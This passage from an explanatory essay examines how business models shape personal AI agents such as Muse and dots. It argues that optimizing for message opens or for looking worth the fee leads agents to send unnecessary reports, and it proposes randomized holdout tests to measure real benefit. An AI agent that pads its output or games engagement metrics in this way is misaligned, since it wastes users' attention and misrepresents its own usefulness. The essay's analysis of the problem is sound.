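| Sends one message that needs a decision | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Sends that message and five minor tips | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The third agent is the best and the first appears useless when they are judged by how many messages users open, but the reverse is true for the user. A company that tuned its agent to get more messages opened would move from the first towards the third, even if everyone on the team sincerely wanted to help.

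The strength of this temptation depends on how the company makes money. Advertisers pay for attention, so an advertising company benefits from time spent even when the user doesn't. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, and has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from it, according to Constantin (2026), *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. The promise removes one reason to prolong conversations, but it doesn't show how Muse chooses among shops when it buys something.

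A subscription company earns the same fee whether it sends a customer two messages a day or twenty, but it pays for the computing behind each one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots were compute-intensive, which was one reason for the limited release in September. Cost gives OpenAI and Anthropic some reason to keep their agents quiet. This restraint is weaker than it looks, because computing gets cheaper and a customer who hears nothing for a month may wonder why they are paying. Agents built to show customers they are worth the fee will tend to send unnecessary reports.

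Whether people keep paying for an agent is a better measure than how many of its messages they open, since they can cancel one that annoys them. But they may also stay because the agent comes with a subscription they want anyway, as Duet does, or because they have connected a dozen apps to it and don't want to repeat the setup with another agent.

A company could measure benefit more directly by withholding some messages at random. Suppose a dot is about to remind 2,000 people of an unsent invoice, and OpenAI holds back half of the reminders for a week. If 90% of the people who are reminded send the invoice within that week, and 80% of the others send it anyway, the reminder led about 10 people in every 100 to send it. Going by the acceptance rate, OpenAI would have credited the reminder with all 90. The other 80 would have sent the invoice without the reminder, though they may still have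 been glad of it.

In such a test, some of the people who got no reminder would be paid late, and a company shouldn't withhold a warning about a medical appointment or a tax deadline. The harm would be small if the test withheld suggestions about cheaper TVs or dinner. The test would also fill the gap that Tang and colleagues describe, since it would record what happens when the agent offers no help.
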